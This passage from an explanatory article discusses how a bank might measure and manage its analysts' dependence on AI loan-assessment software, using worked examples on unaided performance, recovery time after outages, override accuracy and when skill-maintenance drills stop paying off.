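Park and colleagues recommend such "fire drills", but they base the advice on their model and haven't tried the drills in workplaces. The armed forces have long faced a similar problem, because soldiers must be ready for tasks they may never have to perform for real. MITRE, an American research organisation, reviewed research on keeping up skills in *The Doing* (2021) and wrote that system developers have struggled for decades to find the most cost-effective way to do it.

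### Measuring how dependent the organisation is

To find out whether any of this is working, the bank needs to measure what people can do unaided, how quickly they recover when the AI becomes unavailable, and how well they override it.

To measure *unaided performance*, the bank could have analysts assess a random selection of old applications without AI every few months. It should report their actual scores as well as the benefit of using AI. In Heydari's example, a team's score with AI falls from 90 to 85 while its unaided score falls from 80 to 70, so the apparent benefit of AI rises from 10 points to 15 even though the team is doing worse. To learn whether AI use caused the drop, the bank would also have to compare teams randomly assigned to different practice schedules.

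To measure *recovery time*, the bank would set a minimum level of output and count the days a team took to reach it without AI. Suppose the desk needs to handle 50 applications a week to deal with urgent cases. If it starts at 40 a week and reaches 50 after eight working days, the bank needs a second supplier or extra staff to cover those eight days. Repeating the drill would show whether practice had shortened the recovery time.

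To measure *justified overrides*, the bank would record rejections of the software's wrong answers separately from rejections of its right ones. In an invented example, one analyst handles 400 files a year, and the software gets 20 of them wrong.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she overrides | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Right answers she overrides | 8 of 380 | 2 of 380 |
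| Share of her overrides that are justified | 60% | 75% |
| Errors that remain | 16 | 16 |

Her overrides look better in the second year, and the total number of errors hasn't changed. But she now catches only half as many of the software's mistakes. If missing a mistake costs the bank more than rejecting a correct recommendation, the bank is worse off.

The bank can't get all of these figures from its ordinary records, because it never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. It could ask two senior analysts to review a random sample independently, or add test files with known errors.

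### When practice is wasted

If AI becomes reliable enough, the bank may lose more output to practice than the practice saves during outages. Suppose working unaided one day in five keeps the analyst's unaided output at 60 applications a week instead of 48. The practice would reduce output by 240 applications over a 50-week year and save 12 in each week-long outage. It would be justified on output alone only if there were at least 20 such outages a year.

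Catching errors could still justify the practice. If each application is worth $300, the year's practice costs $72,000. If an uncaught error costs $5,000, the analyst has to catch 15 more errors a year to make up for that expense. She handles about 4,000 files, so software that is wrong on 1% of them makes about 40 errors, and catching an extra 15 might be possible. If the software is wrong on only 0.1%, it makes about four errors, and the practice would lose money even if she caught them all, unless one of them could do far more damage than usual.

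Heydari's model adds two more cases in which general practice is wasteful. One is when the software can warn people where it is likely to fail. A perfect, free warning would let the analyst work independently on only the fifth of cases where the AI fails. A warning that caught 80% of failures and wrongly flagged 20% of the other cases would still work better than having her attempt every case, but one that caught 60% and wrongly flagged 40% would not.

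Following the AI is also better when too little time is left to benefit from the practice. If the work ends after 14 cases, following the AI throughout gives the best result of any fixed schedule. Over 30 cases, working independently gives about 2% more value, and over 60 cases about 4% more.

A new model can also make people's earlier practice less useful by failing on different cases. In Heydari's example, the independently trained person loses her advantage if four of the AI's five weak spots move, even though the AI is still 80% accurate. The bank should therefore test people against each new version and update the cases they practise on.

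The objection is strongest for work where errors do little harm or are easy to see, people can relearn the skill quickly, and another system can take over. It is weaker for decisions such as whether to approve a loan, where mistakes may not show up for years. A bank can end its analysts' practice in a day but may need months to rebuild their skill, so it would do better to reduce practice gradually and keep a few analysts in practice until its own tests show that it no longer needs to.
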